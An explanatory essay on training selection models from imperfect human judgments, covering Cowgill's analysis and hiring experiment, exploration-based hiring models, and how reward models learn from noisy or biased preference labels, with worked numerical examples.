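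Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tested a newer approach on simulated robots. They created six demonstrators by mixing actions from a well-trained controller and a poorly trained one, with the share of good actions ranging from 10% to 90%. Their method trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. It gives higher scores to actions more typical of skilled demonstrators, then uses those scores to improve its estimates of who is skilled. An expert has to check at least one action to establish which end of the scale is good. The robot then practices in the simulator, using the scores as its reward.

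| Robot | Average in the training data | Ordinary copy | ILEED | Pan and colleagues' method | Practice guided by good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,016 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,989 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 191 | 21 | 17 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 3,097 | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 3,703 |

The ordinary copies did far worse than the average of their own training data. The new method did nearly as well as, or slightly better than, a robot guided only by the good actions. Some of the new method's advantage over the ordinary copies and ILEED comes from practice in the simulator, which neither of them had.

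The method learns from differences between demonstrators, so it works less well when they are similar. When Pan and colleagues made only 5% to 15% of each of the six demonstrators' actions good, just 43% to 79% of the actions that the network first labeled as good were good. Practice in the simulator later raised this to at least 88%. Recruiters are also unlikely to differ only in how often they follow the same good policy. If they all undervalue applicants without a degree to the same extent, comparing them will not reveal it.

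*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) argues that a learner that only copies an expert cannot outperform that expert, because it has no signal to correct the expert's mistakes. This is too strong when the learner copies a group whose members make different mistakes, since a vote can correct those. It does hold for mistakes that the whole group makes. In the paper's method, the learner also tries its own actions and relies less on the expert when its own results are better. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard method that learned without an expert.

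### Is a biased copy easier to audit?

Defenders of automated selection can reply that a biased copy is at least consistent, so people can test it. IEEE Spectrum argues that the authorities caught St George's only because the school's bias was written into a program, which gave the commission concrete evidence. An auditor would typically need about 40 comparable applicants from each of two groups to show that human recruiters accept 60% of one and 30% of the other. With a program, the auditor can submit one application twice under different names and compare the scores.

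But the test helps only if someone runs it and acts on the result. Before the lecturers went to the commission, internal reviewers at St George's had noticed that names and birthplaces affected the scores. Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions data and would make little difference. The commission criticized the staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

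Audits may also miss worse discrimination by people. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Lowry and Macpherson worried about what this implied about other schools, but cautioned that such percentages mean little unless we know who applied.

A model that learns its own rules is harder to audit. Amazon's team made its models neutral to the particular terms it had found, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways. A model that uses 50,000 terms can often infer an applicant's sex from hobbies, colleges or phrasing, and an audit that changes only the name on an application won't detect this.

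Teodorescu and colleagues propose checking graders for bias before training a model on their grades. They gave graders questionnaires about, for example, their trust in their own feelings and their views on women's rights. They found that systematic differences between graders can exist and that a model can account for some of them if someone measures them during training. Records of past decisions rarely include such information. A firm can still audit the finished model, but until it corrects any bias it finds, the model's consistency harms the people it disfavors. For example, if recruiters accept 30% of a group, a model that always makes their most likely choice rejects the whole group.

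## What changes when the record includes how the chosen candidates turned out?

A firm may also know how the people its recruiters accepted turned out, including the few from a disfavored group. If those few did much better than the others accepted, a model that learns from these results can rank applicants from that group highest.

Cowgill worked out when this happens with the composite label, which is positive only if a recruiter chose a candidate for an interview and the candidate then passed it. A company can build this label from a list of applicants and a list of job offers, without knowing who got an interview.

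### How noise can correct a bias

In Cowgill's model, a recruiter has one interview to give and two applicants to choose from. Say one is a self-taught programmer and the other went to a famous university, and the self-taught programmer is more likely to pass. The recruiter earns a reward if the chosen applicant passes, but also enjoys choosing the graduate. Chance influences, such as the recruiter's mood that day, sometimes tip the choice. The recruiter picks the self-taught programmer when

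reward × p1 + chance influence > reward × p0 + taste for the graduate

where p1 is the probability that the self-taught programmer would pass and p0 is the probability that the graduate would. Let q be how often the recruiter picks the self-taught programmer. Cowgill considers recruiters who make this better choice at most half the time, so more noise means a higher q.

The composite label is positive for a share q × p1 of the self-taught programmers and a share (1 − q) × p0 of the graduates. With enough data, the algorithm learns these two shares and then always picks the type with the higher one.

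Suppose self-taught programmers would pass 60% of the time and graduates 20%. The firm has 1,000 interviews to give, and one applicant of each type competes for each interview. If q is 0.3, recruiters interview 300 self-taught programmers, of whom 180 pass, and 700 graduates, of whom 140 pass. The composite label is positive for 18% of all the self-taught applicants and 14% of all the graduates. The algorithm picks the self-taught programmer every time, and 600 of its 1,000 choices pass, compared with 320 of the recruiters' choices. A model trained on decision labels would pick the graduate every time, because recruiters chose the graduate 70% of the time, and only 200 of its choices would pass.

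If q is 0.2, recruiters interview 200 self-taught programmers, of whom 120 pass, and 800 graduates, of whom 160 pass. The composite label is now positive for 12% of the self-taught programmers and 16% of the graduates, so the algorithm always picks the graduate. Only 20% of its picks pass, compared with 28% of the recruiters' picks, because the recruiters interview some self-taught programmers by chance.

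| How often recruiters pick the better type (q) | Recruiters' pass rate | Model trained on decision labels | Model trained on composite labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 20% | 60% |

The composite label favors the better type when

q × p1 > (1 − q) × p0

Adding q × p0 to both sides gives q × (p0 + p1) > p0, so the condition is

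q > p0 / (p0 + p1)

In the example the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. With decision labels it is always 50%.

The threshold depends on how many times as often the better type passes the interview. If it passes twice as often, recruiters have to pick it at least a third of the time, but if it passes nine times as often, one time in ten is enough. Large mistakes are therefore easier to correct than small ones. The ratio can only be large if the interview is hard to pass. If 80% of graduates pass, no other group can pass more than 1.25 times as often, so the threshold is at least 44%. When nearly everyone passes the later stage, the composite label is hardly better than the decision label.

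A firm that recorded who got an interview could instead train a model on whether those people passed. Among the people interviewed, 60% of self-taught programmers and 20% of graduates pass, whatever the value of q. In principle, any noise in the firm's choices would then be enough for the model to learn which group does better. But if q were 0.01, 1,000 interviews would include only ten self-taught programmers.

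### Why a good fit can be a bad sign

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) states these results as general propositions. Recruiters who are biased and perfectly consistent never interview the better type, so the algorithm has no evidence against their bias and copies it exactly. If biased recruiters are slightly noisy, the algorithm does worse than they do, but if they are noisy enough, it does better. When recruiters have no bias, the algorithm improves on their decisions simply by removing the noise.

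In the biased cases, close agreement with the recruiters is a reason for concern. When q is 0.1, the algorithm agrees with them 90% of the time and has a pass rate of 20%. When q is 0.3, it agrees with them 30% of the time and has a pass rate of 60%. Cowgill concludes that engineers who avoid settings where models fit past data poorly will avoid the settings where a model could reduce bias the most. But a poor fit is not in itself a good sign, since a model trained on random labels would also fit poorly.

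Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but more biased towards what they know. If so, a firm that trains a model only on its most experienced recruiters' decisions may get less evidence about the applicants those recruiters overlook.

Even with enough noise, the algorithm corrects only part of the bias. At q = 0.3, it estimates that self-taught programmers are about 1.3 times as likely to succeed as graduates (18% against 14%), when they are actually 3 times as likely. The error makes no difference if the firm has no other information about candidates. But a real model also uses other cues, so it could rank a graduate with somewhat better test scores above a self-taught programmer who is much more likely to pass. Cowgill shows that the estimate is right only if recruiters choose between the two types at random.

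### What if the exceptions were not random?

The model assumes that the recruiters' noise is unrelated to how good an applicant is. If recruiters make exceptions for a reason that isn't in the record, as with the applicants they met at a careers fair, the algorithm can do harm even when q is above the threshold.

Suppose recruiters interview a self-taught programmer only when a trusted colleague recommends one, which happens 30% of the time. Of the self-taught programmers with a recommendation, 60% pass the interview, but only 10% of the others would. The record is the same as before, with 180 passes among the self-taught programmers and 140 among the graduates, so the algorithm again picks the self-taught programmer every time. But 250 of its 1,000 choices pass (180 with a recommendation and 70 without), compared with 320 of the recruiters' choices.

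To tell the two situations apart, a firm that didn't store the recommendations would have to interview some self-taught programmers whom its recruiters would reject.

### The experiment with software engineers

Cowgill's 2020 paper describes an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained its algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, using the schools, employers, skills and other words in each résumé to predict who would get an offer. Its developers did not try to correct for the fact that recruiters had chosen whom to interview.

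Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 applications and flagged about 800 that it gave at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the flagged applicants, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters interviewed about half of the flagged applicants who reached them, while the automatic invitations led to interviews for about 80%. Most of the remaining 20% had already taken another job. With 400 people in each group, that is 200 interviews versus 320, so the automatic invitations added about 120 interviews with people the recruiters would have rejected. If the automatically invited group had received, say, 36 more offers, those 120 people would have had a pass rate of 30%. Cowgill used this calculation to measure how well the algorithm's choices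 did when recruiters disagreed with them.

Applicants whom the algorithm chose but the recruiters did not were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer than applicants whom both chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and 12% less likely to show evidence of competing offers in salary negotiations. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted.

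The algorithm also increased hiring of people with unusual backgrounds, and the productivity gains came from them. They included women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral or previous experience. Cowgill reports that the effects were strongest for candidates whom recruiters had been unlikely to choose but had judged inconsistently, as the paper's model predicts. This is the most direct evidence that noise in the recruiters' decisions made the correction possible, but it's hard to assess because the draft's section on the role of noise has a heading but no text.

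Recruiters may also have given the wrong weight to a few things. A weighted sum of a few résumé features produced 70% to 90% of the algorithm's benefit. This resembles the older findings on clinicians and admissions committees, although here nobody knew the right features and weights in advance. Cowgill suggests that finding them may require the larger model.

The algorithm's choices did better on ratings of leadership and cultural fit, but not on general aptitude. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from a field experiment that AI assessment captures soft skills and potential that people overlook.

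Recruiters added little once the company had the algorithm's score. When they knew the algorithm had chosen an applicant, they agreed in 85% of cases where the applicant hadn't withdrawn, compared with 60% when they judged alone. Their ratings of flagged applicants predicted who would pass the interviews, but not after Cowgill controlled for the algorithm's score.

The experiment also shows why judging an algorithm by its weights can be misleading. Suppose a model deducts 5 points from people with no work experience, while recruiters behave as if they deducted 15. Someone who inspects the model will see a penalty, but switching from recruiters to the model helps those people. Cowgill found that the algorithm's weight on a trait and its effect on applicants with that trait often had opposite signs.

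### The interviewers are human too

The company's own employees decided whether a candidate passed, in mostly unstructured interviews. If they share the recruiters' bias, the composite label will contain that bias twice.

Suppose interviewers fail half of the self-taught programmers who deserve to pass. Their recorded pass rate falls from 60% to 30%, and the threshold for q rises from 25% to 40%. At q = 0.3, the composite label is positive for 9% of self-taught programmers and 14% of graduates, so the algorithm picks the graduates. If interviewers failed more than two thirds of the deserving self-taught programmers, the label would be positive more often for graduates even if recruiters chose at random. Cowgill likewise finds that no amount of noise among recruiters can help when graders are biased enough.

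The experiment's higher pass rate and better ratings for cultural fit are based on the opinions of the company's staff, and the algorithm had learned from similar opinions. Productivity, measured in lines of code, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on an interviewer's opinion, though it's a crude measure of a programmer's work. The company reviewed all new code for quality and didn't reward people for the number of lines, so employees had little reason to pad their code.

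### Two labels from the same firm

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared models trained on different labels from one Fortune 500 company. The data covered 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science, made between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants without an interview, and about 10% of the interviews led to a hire.

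An imitation model learned from decision labels to predict whom the recruiters would interview. A hiring model learned from outcome labels, using only applicants who had been interviewed, to predict who would get an offer and accept it. Li and colleagues did not train the hiring model on decision or composite labels because neither separates a recruiter's decision from the quality of that decision.

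The imitation model predicted interviews better than the hiring model predicted hires. It ranked an applicant who got an interview above one who didn't 77% of the time, while the hiring model ranked an interviewee who was hired above one who wasn't 64% of the time. But interviewees with higher scores from the imitation model were slightly less likely to be hired. Li and colleagues also had each model pick its top half of the interviewees. The company had hired about 17% of the people only the hiring model picked, compared with about 7% of those only the imitation model picked.

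This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have been good at removing the weakest applicants before the interviews. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so strict recruiters can be compared with lenient ones. If recruiters could spot good applicants, the people strict recruiters let through should have been hired more often, but they were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters let through.

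The same result supports the assumption Cowgill's model depends on, because it suggests that these recruiters knew nothing useful beyond what was in the record. They never met the applicants and had little more information than the models did. Recruiters who talk to applicants before choosing whom to interview might well know more.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

An algorithm retrained on its own choices learns nothing about the people it never interviews. Noise in recruiters' decisions produces some evidence about such people, but Cowgill points out that this is an inefficient way to explore, because recruiters' moods don't lead them to the applicants the firm knows least about.

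Li and colleagues therefore built an exploring model, which gives extra points to applicants whose prospects are uncertain:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The extra points are called the exploration bonus. Adding them moves the score roughly to the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the model ranks people by how good they could plausibly be. The uncertainty depends on how unusual an applicant's cues are:

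uncertainty = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here *x* is the applicant's list of cues and *x̄* is the average list. *V* is a matrix that adds up how much the cues varied, separately and together, in the training data. The bonus is therefore largest for someone far from average on cues that varied little. With a single rare trait, the uncertainty is about 1/√m, where *m* is the number of people in the training data who have the trait.

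Suppose the training data include 2,500 people, 50 of whom have a theater degree. A new applicant with that degree has an uncertainty of 0.14 and gets a bonus of 0.27, while other applicants get less than 0.01. If the model predicts a 10% chance of being hired for the theater graduate and 20% for someone else, their scores are 0.37 and about 0.21, and the theater graduate gets the interview. Once the data include 500 theater graduates, the bonus falls to 0.08. If their predicted chance is still 10%, they score 0.18 and other applicants rank above them again. If they have done well, their predicted chance rises and they no longer need the bonus to get an interview.

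The table compares the models with the recruiters on applications from January 2018 onwards, with the same number of interviews for each. The hiring yield is the share of interviewees whom the company would hire. Nobody ran the models live, so their yield is estimated from similar applicants whom recruiters had interviewed.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Hiring yield | Black or Hispanic | Women |
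|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Hiring model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models appear to choose much better than the recruiters. The evidence is weaker for borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would not. The company would hire an estimated 8.5% of those the hiring model scored above the median and 5.6% of those it scored below. That difference is only slightly larger than its standard error.

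The hiring model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, even though it learned from outcomes rather than recruiters' choices. Fewer than 30 Black and Hispanic applicants were hired over the whole period, under 5% of all hires, so the model had very few successes among them to learn from. Bias among the interviewers may also partly explain the low number, and outcome labels of this kind can't remove that bias.

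Exploring led the model to interview far more Black and Hispanic applicants and lowered its yield by an estimated five points, but it still did much better than the recruiters. Li and colleagues infer that the recruiters were often choosing weaker applicants over stronger ones from the same group. The exploring model had no diversity target, but its cues included race, ethnicity and sex, so belonging to a small group could itself raise an applicant's bonus. When Li and colleagues removed those cues, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the yield fell slightly.

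A quota worked less well. When Li and colleagues required the hiring model's choices to match the makeup of the applicant pool in each batch of 100 applications, its yield dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They think the quota was too rigid because it forced the model to take weak minority applicants in some batches and pass over strong ones in others.

All these yields measure whether the company would hire someone, which still depends on its own staff's opinion and the applicant's willingness to accept. The recruiters might have been looking for people who would do well in the job even if they were harder to hire, but the little evidence available suggests otherwise. Among 180 employees with performance ratings, those the imitation model scored highly were less likely to get the top rating. For the hiring and exploring models, the relationship was positive but too weak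 to distinguish from zero.

The study also greatly limited how much the exploring model could explore. If it chose 50 theater graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. Neither model showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months, so the results mostly reflect which candidates the bonus favored at the start.

Li and colleagues tested what learning might add by simulating a steady improvement in Black applicants during 2018, until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the hiring model because it was already selecting more Black applicants. The hiring model eventually detected it too, but had passed over many strong applicants in the meantime. In simulations where minority applicants got worse instead, the exploring model selected far fewer of them once it had detected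 the decline.

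## How do recorded decisions compare with preference labels as training data?

A firm without outcome data can also pay people to compare applications and train a model on their answers. Chatbot developers use the same method on a large scale. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same question, and a reward model learns from many of these preference labels to score any reply. Like recorded decisions, these labels are human opinions, so they contain both noise and shared bias.

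### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item *i* a score rᵢ and assumes that

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.69 gives two thirds, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities the same because they depend only on the differences.

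Training looks for the scores that make the raters' answers most probable, by minimizing

loss = − average of log σ(r of the preferred item − r of the rejected item)

If a reward model scores one essay 0.69 higher than another, each rater who prefers the higher-scored essay adds 0.41 to the training loss, and each rater who prefers the other adds 1.10. When two in three raters prefer the first essay, the average loss is lowest if that essay scores 0.69 higher. The reward model therefore learns how often raters prefer one item to another, much as a model trained on decisions learns how often judges accept a case.

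*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each item has a single true score, and raters disagree only because they misjudge the items. Each rater misjudges both items by some amount and picks the one that then looks better. The formula follows if the difference between the two errors always has the same logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped.

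### A better order than any rater gives

Suppose each rater who compares two applications picks the better one two-thirds of the time, and the raters' errors are independent. The majority vote of 5 raters is then right about 79% of the time, and that of 25 raters about 96%.

A ranking can be more accurate than the answers behind it even if raters compare each pair only once. Suppose raters judge all 4,950 possible pairs of 100 applications, again with two thirds of the answers right, and the applications are ranked by number of wins. Many of the errors cancel because each application is in 99 comparisons. Two applications that are 30 places apart in the true order differ by ten wins on average, and the ranking orders them correctly about 93% of the time. Over all pairs, the ranking is right about 86% of the time, compared with 67% for the raters.

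In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied the order that contradicts the fewest answers when raters compare each pair of items once. They proved that, with high probability, the average item in this order is within a fixed number of places of its true position, however long the list is, and the largest error grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The exact order can't be recovered reliably, because only one noisy answer compares any two neighbors directly. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) notes that if raters can repeat comparisons, repeating each one a number of times proportional to log *n* is enough to sort *n* items correctly with high probability.

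Braverman and Mossel assume independent errors, but say that their proofs can be adapted to cases where each answer is more likely right than wrong whatever the other answers were. Shared bias violates even this weaker condition. If raters tend to prefer the longer of two applications, they will mostly get the same pairs wrong.

### Averaging without repeated labels

Labeling projects rarely collect so many comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that in chatbot training, each reply is usually compared with only one other, so 1,000 replies get 500 comparisons. Public chatbot rankings collect far more. One had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 per model.

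A reward model calculates an item's score from its features, so every comparison helps to set the same weights. The model can therefore learn even when each item is compared only once, which is too little data to estimate a separate score for each item. Suppose the application with the higher test score is better, and raters choose it two times in three when the test scores differ by one standard deviation. If a thousand raters each compare a different pair with that difference, about 667 will choose correctly. The model will then estimate a weight of 0.69 per standard deviation, give or take 0.07, and will order every such pair correctly, including pairs that nobody compared.

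For text, the features come from a language model's internal representation of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true scores vary smoothly with these features, a suitable neural network predicts the raters' preferences more and more accurately as the number of comparisons grows. They also argue that the Bradley–Terry formula isn't essential, because picking the best item requires only the right order, which an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can also learn. This is encouraging for recorded decisions, since such classifiers train on labels like "accepted" or "rejected".

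A reward model learns more from clear-cut comparisons than from close ones. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on the reward lost by choosing the item with the highest learned score instead of the best item. When the squared error of the scores falls to a thousandth of its previous value, the bound also falls to about a thousandth if the best item always wins clearly, but only to a tenth if many comparisons are close to a coin toss.

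A preference label records which item won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model has to infer the reasons from patterns across similar comparisons. If the better applications in the data also tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length.

### What wrong labels cost

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how well reward models learn when many labels are wrong. They treated the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as correct and used it to compare 300 pairs of chatbot replies for each of 1,000 questions, 300,000 pairs in all. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. They then trained much smaller reward models on the labels and used them to choose the best of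 up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new questions.

The large model's quality scores for the chosen replies kept rising with the number of comparisons *M*, with or without the reversed labels. They rose slowly, roughly in line with √(log M). On that formula, repeating the improvement seen from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would require a total of about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Noise made the results less regular, reducing the variation the formula explained from about 99% with clean labels to 95% to 96%. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the errors average out. In their theory, noise doesn't affect the growth rate but changes the size of the gain they can guarantee.

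These errors were unusually harmless because they were independent and because the Bradley–Terry formula reverses a label most often when two replies are almost equally good, so a wrong label matters little. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful kind. They took labels that raters had given on a seven-level scale, from strongly preferring one reply to strongly preferring the other, and replaced some of them with a random level. They then tested the resulting models on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two replies.

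| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

When 75% of the labels were replaced at random, about a third of all labels favored the wrong reply, because three of the seven rating levels favor the wrong reply. The model lost 12 points of accuracy but was still far better than guessing. Moving every label one level up or down did no measurable harm, which suggests that raters can be careless about how much better a reply is if they correctly pick the better one.

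### When raters want different things

Raters may also disagree because they have different values. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training then combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines an item's Borda score as the probability that a rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

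Suppose 60% of raters rank three essays A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Essay A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda score, or average win rate, is 60%. Essay B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so it scores 70%. Essay C scores 20%. The reward model puts B first, although most raters rank A first.

Without C, the model would have put A first. C might be a slightly weaker version of B that nobody would choose, but including it gives B easy wins. Adding similar options can change the winner under Borda-like rules, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among their known weaknesses. The model's top-ranked essay can therefore depend on which essays the project includes.

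Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. For example, a rater might prefer A to B for clarity, B to C for accuracy, and C to A for brevity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that comparisons of two items can't reveal which groups of raters exist or what each group wants. Raters have to rank at least three items to reveal that.

A common remedy is to estimate how reliable each rater is. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models that use

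P(rater *u* prefers i to j) = σ(γᵤ × (rᵢ − rⱼ))

where γᵤ is high for consistent raters. If one item leads by 1, a rater with γ = 2 picks it 88% of the time and a rater with γ = 0.5 only 62%. The model gives more weight to the first rater. This works well when raters differ in care or skill. But in the example with three essays, the 40% who dislike A would look unreliable for disagreeing with the majority, and the model would discount a consistent opinion as noise.

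### Errors and tastes that raters share

Raters also make more mistakes on some kinds of content than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran software that flags suspicious labels on five well-known datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in the cleanest dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Some of the flagged labels may be honest differences of opinion. They attribute errors to fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise, and expect more of them on complex or ambiguous questions.

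Pan, Yang and colleagues propose leaving out labels that conflict with those of similar items. This can remove scattered mistakes. But when most raters make the same mistake on all the similar items, the correct labels are the ones that conflict, so the method leaves them out.

Tastes that raters share cause errors of this kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Suppose raters add 0.5 to a reply's score for each extra 100 words, regardless of content. A reply that is 200 words longer than another but 0.8 worse will still score 0.2 higher, and raters will prefer it 55% of the time. A perfectly trained reward model will rank the longer reply first every time.

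Reward models do pick up such tastes, though not always in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models of human preferences favored structured replies 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. It also found a matching imbalance between the chosen and rejected replies in the training data of widely used reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models on math answers of different lengths. DeBERTa, an older model, rewarded wordiness, while some state-of-the-art models had overcorrected and penalized it.

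### Ten places for 200 applicants

Recorded decisions can also serve as comparisons. Suppose a graduate program admits 10 of 200 applicants. Each of the 10 was chosen over each of the 190 others, which gives 10 × 190 = 1,900 pairs. Someone could train a reward model on these pairs as if they were 1,900 preference labels.

Admitting 10 of 200 applicants produces 1,900 pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant, but these pairs contain far less information than 1,900 independent preference labels. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 people from 200, so the result can convey at most about 54 bits, the same as 54 answers to evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. Errors are also shared between pairs. If the committee admitted one person because it had mixed up two files, up to 190 of the pairs are wrong. The result also gives no order for the 45 pairs among the admitted or the 17,955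 among the rejected, so it can't show which of the ten admitted students is the strongest.

A better model treats the round as a single choice. The Plackett–Luce model, which Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, describe as the extension of Bradley–Terry to whole rankings, imagines the committee filling one place at a time. Each remaining applicant gets the next place with probability

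weight of the applicant / total weight of everyone still in the running

where an applicant's weight is e raised to the power of their score. Suppose three applicants have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and there are two places. The committee takes the first two if it picks them in either order, so the probability is 3/6 × 2/3 + 2/6 × 3/4, or about 58%. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry probabilities that each of them beats the third gives 3/4 × 2/3 = 50%. Done this way, the probabilities of the three possible results add up to only 80%, because the calculation ignores how the pairs depend on each other.

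The quota also makes it misleading to treat each applicant's result as a separate label. In a strong year, the program may reject people who are better than those it admits in a weak year. If a new preparatory course happened to be popular in the strong year, a model that ignores the year may learn to rate applicants lower for taking it. Comparing applicants only within the same round avoids this, since they all faced the same competition.

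Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, worked out which admission rules a model can represent. A model that compares each applicant's score with a fixed cut-off can't represent any rule with a quota, because a new applicant can displace someone the program would otherwise have admitted. Ranking the applicants and taking the top *k* solves this only if the program itself uses a single ranking.

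Many programs don't. Suppose a school gives one place to the applicant with the best English score and another to the remaining applicant with the best math score.

| Applicant | English | Math | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 2 | Admitted for English |
| Ben | 2 | 9 | Admitted for math |
| Cleo | 8 | 8 | Rejected |

Cleo has the highest total but loses to both others. If Ana hadn't applied, Cleo would have got the place for English. Neither result is strong evidence of how Cleo's quality compares with Ben's. Choosing a balanced group can have stranger effects. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a music program wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. When one more cellist applies, the program takes the cellist and a violinist it had rejected, and drops two bass players.

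Dong and colleagues tested the theory on 199 high school programs in New York, with more than 57,000 students in each of two years. They simulated admissions under the schools' published rules, so the rules stayed the same while the applicants changed. They trained models on the 2021 applicants and tested them on groups that included more and more applicants from 2022. Accuracy barely fell for programs with a single ranking, fell more for programs that fill their places from several lists, and fell most for an invented rule under which one new applicant could change five other results. Under rules with a quota, accuracy fell even for the 2021 applicants the models had trained on, because new competitors changed whether the school would admit them.

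### Which labels are better to learn from?

The table compares typical recorded decisions with typical preference labels. A particular committee or labeling project may differ.

| | Recorded decisions | Preference labels | Which it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The judge or institution has to live with a mistake | The rater loses little by being wrong | Decisions |
| Time spent | Sometimes hours of reading and discussion, sometimes a glance | Usually brief, often under time pressure | Decisions, if the judges read carefully |
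| Information seen | May include interviews or private knowledge | Can be exactly what the model will see | Preferences |
| Poor items | Everything people submitted, if the organisation keeps the rejections | Whatever the project chooses to show | Decisions, if the rejections survive |
| Repeated labels | Rare | As many as the project pays for | Preferences |
| Threshold | Moves with the places and the competition | None, because raters only compare | Preferences |
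| Other motives | Budgets, balance, favors, caution | Finishing quickly, a liking for pleasant style | Preferences, in most cases |

Collecting several hurried judgments can partly make up for the lack of a careful one. Suppose a committee that reads carefully picks the better of two applicants 80% of the time, while a hurried rater does so 67% of the time. A majority vote of seven independent raters would be right about 83% of the time, so a project could beat the committee's accuracy by hiring enough raters. But suppose that in a quarter of the pairs, most raters prefer the worse applicant because that applicant writes more confidently. Then the majority vote of even a very large group would be right at most about 75% of the time. Recorded decisions are therefore most valuable when they come from careful readers judging cases that easily mislead hurried ones.

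A committee that has interviewed the applicants may decide better than raters who saw only the application forms, but a model given only the forms can't use what the committee learned in the interviews. The raters base their answers on information the model also has.

Coverage matters because a model has to guess about items unlike those in its training data. All the replies in Aouad and colleagues' training data came from one competent chatbot, so their reward models had little chance to learn what a terrible reply looks like. A firm's rejected applicants include hopeless candidates as well as people who narrowly missed a place, but the record doesn't separate the two groups. A firm could combine the methods by training a model on its past decisions to learn the broad ranking of applicants, then paying raters to compare those close to the cut-off, where the decisions are noisiest.

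Researchers collecting preference labels can also ask raters how strongly they prefer a reply. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a model on this information, and it made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a model trained only on which reply the raters preferred. A record of acceptances lacks this detail unless the organisation also kept its reviewers' scores.

Outside motives affect preference labels less than recorded decisions, because raters don't have to stay within a budget or please colleagues. A committee may reject a strong applicant because nobody is free to supervise them, and the record looks the same as if the application had been weak. But raters have weaknesses too, and inexpensive labels may give a model little useful information. In the experiments where large models learned from small ones, the large models corrected fewer of the labels' errors in reward modeling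 than in any other task.

### Searching for something better than the examples

A model trained to score items can also score new ones that people haven't judged. Someone could have a language model write 1,000 research proposals and keep the one that scores highest, using a scoring model trained on either editors' decisions or researchers' preferences between proposals. That proposal might be better than any in the training data. A model trained only to imitate people can remove mistakes from what they do, but it isn't trained to improve on them in other ways.

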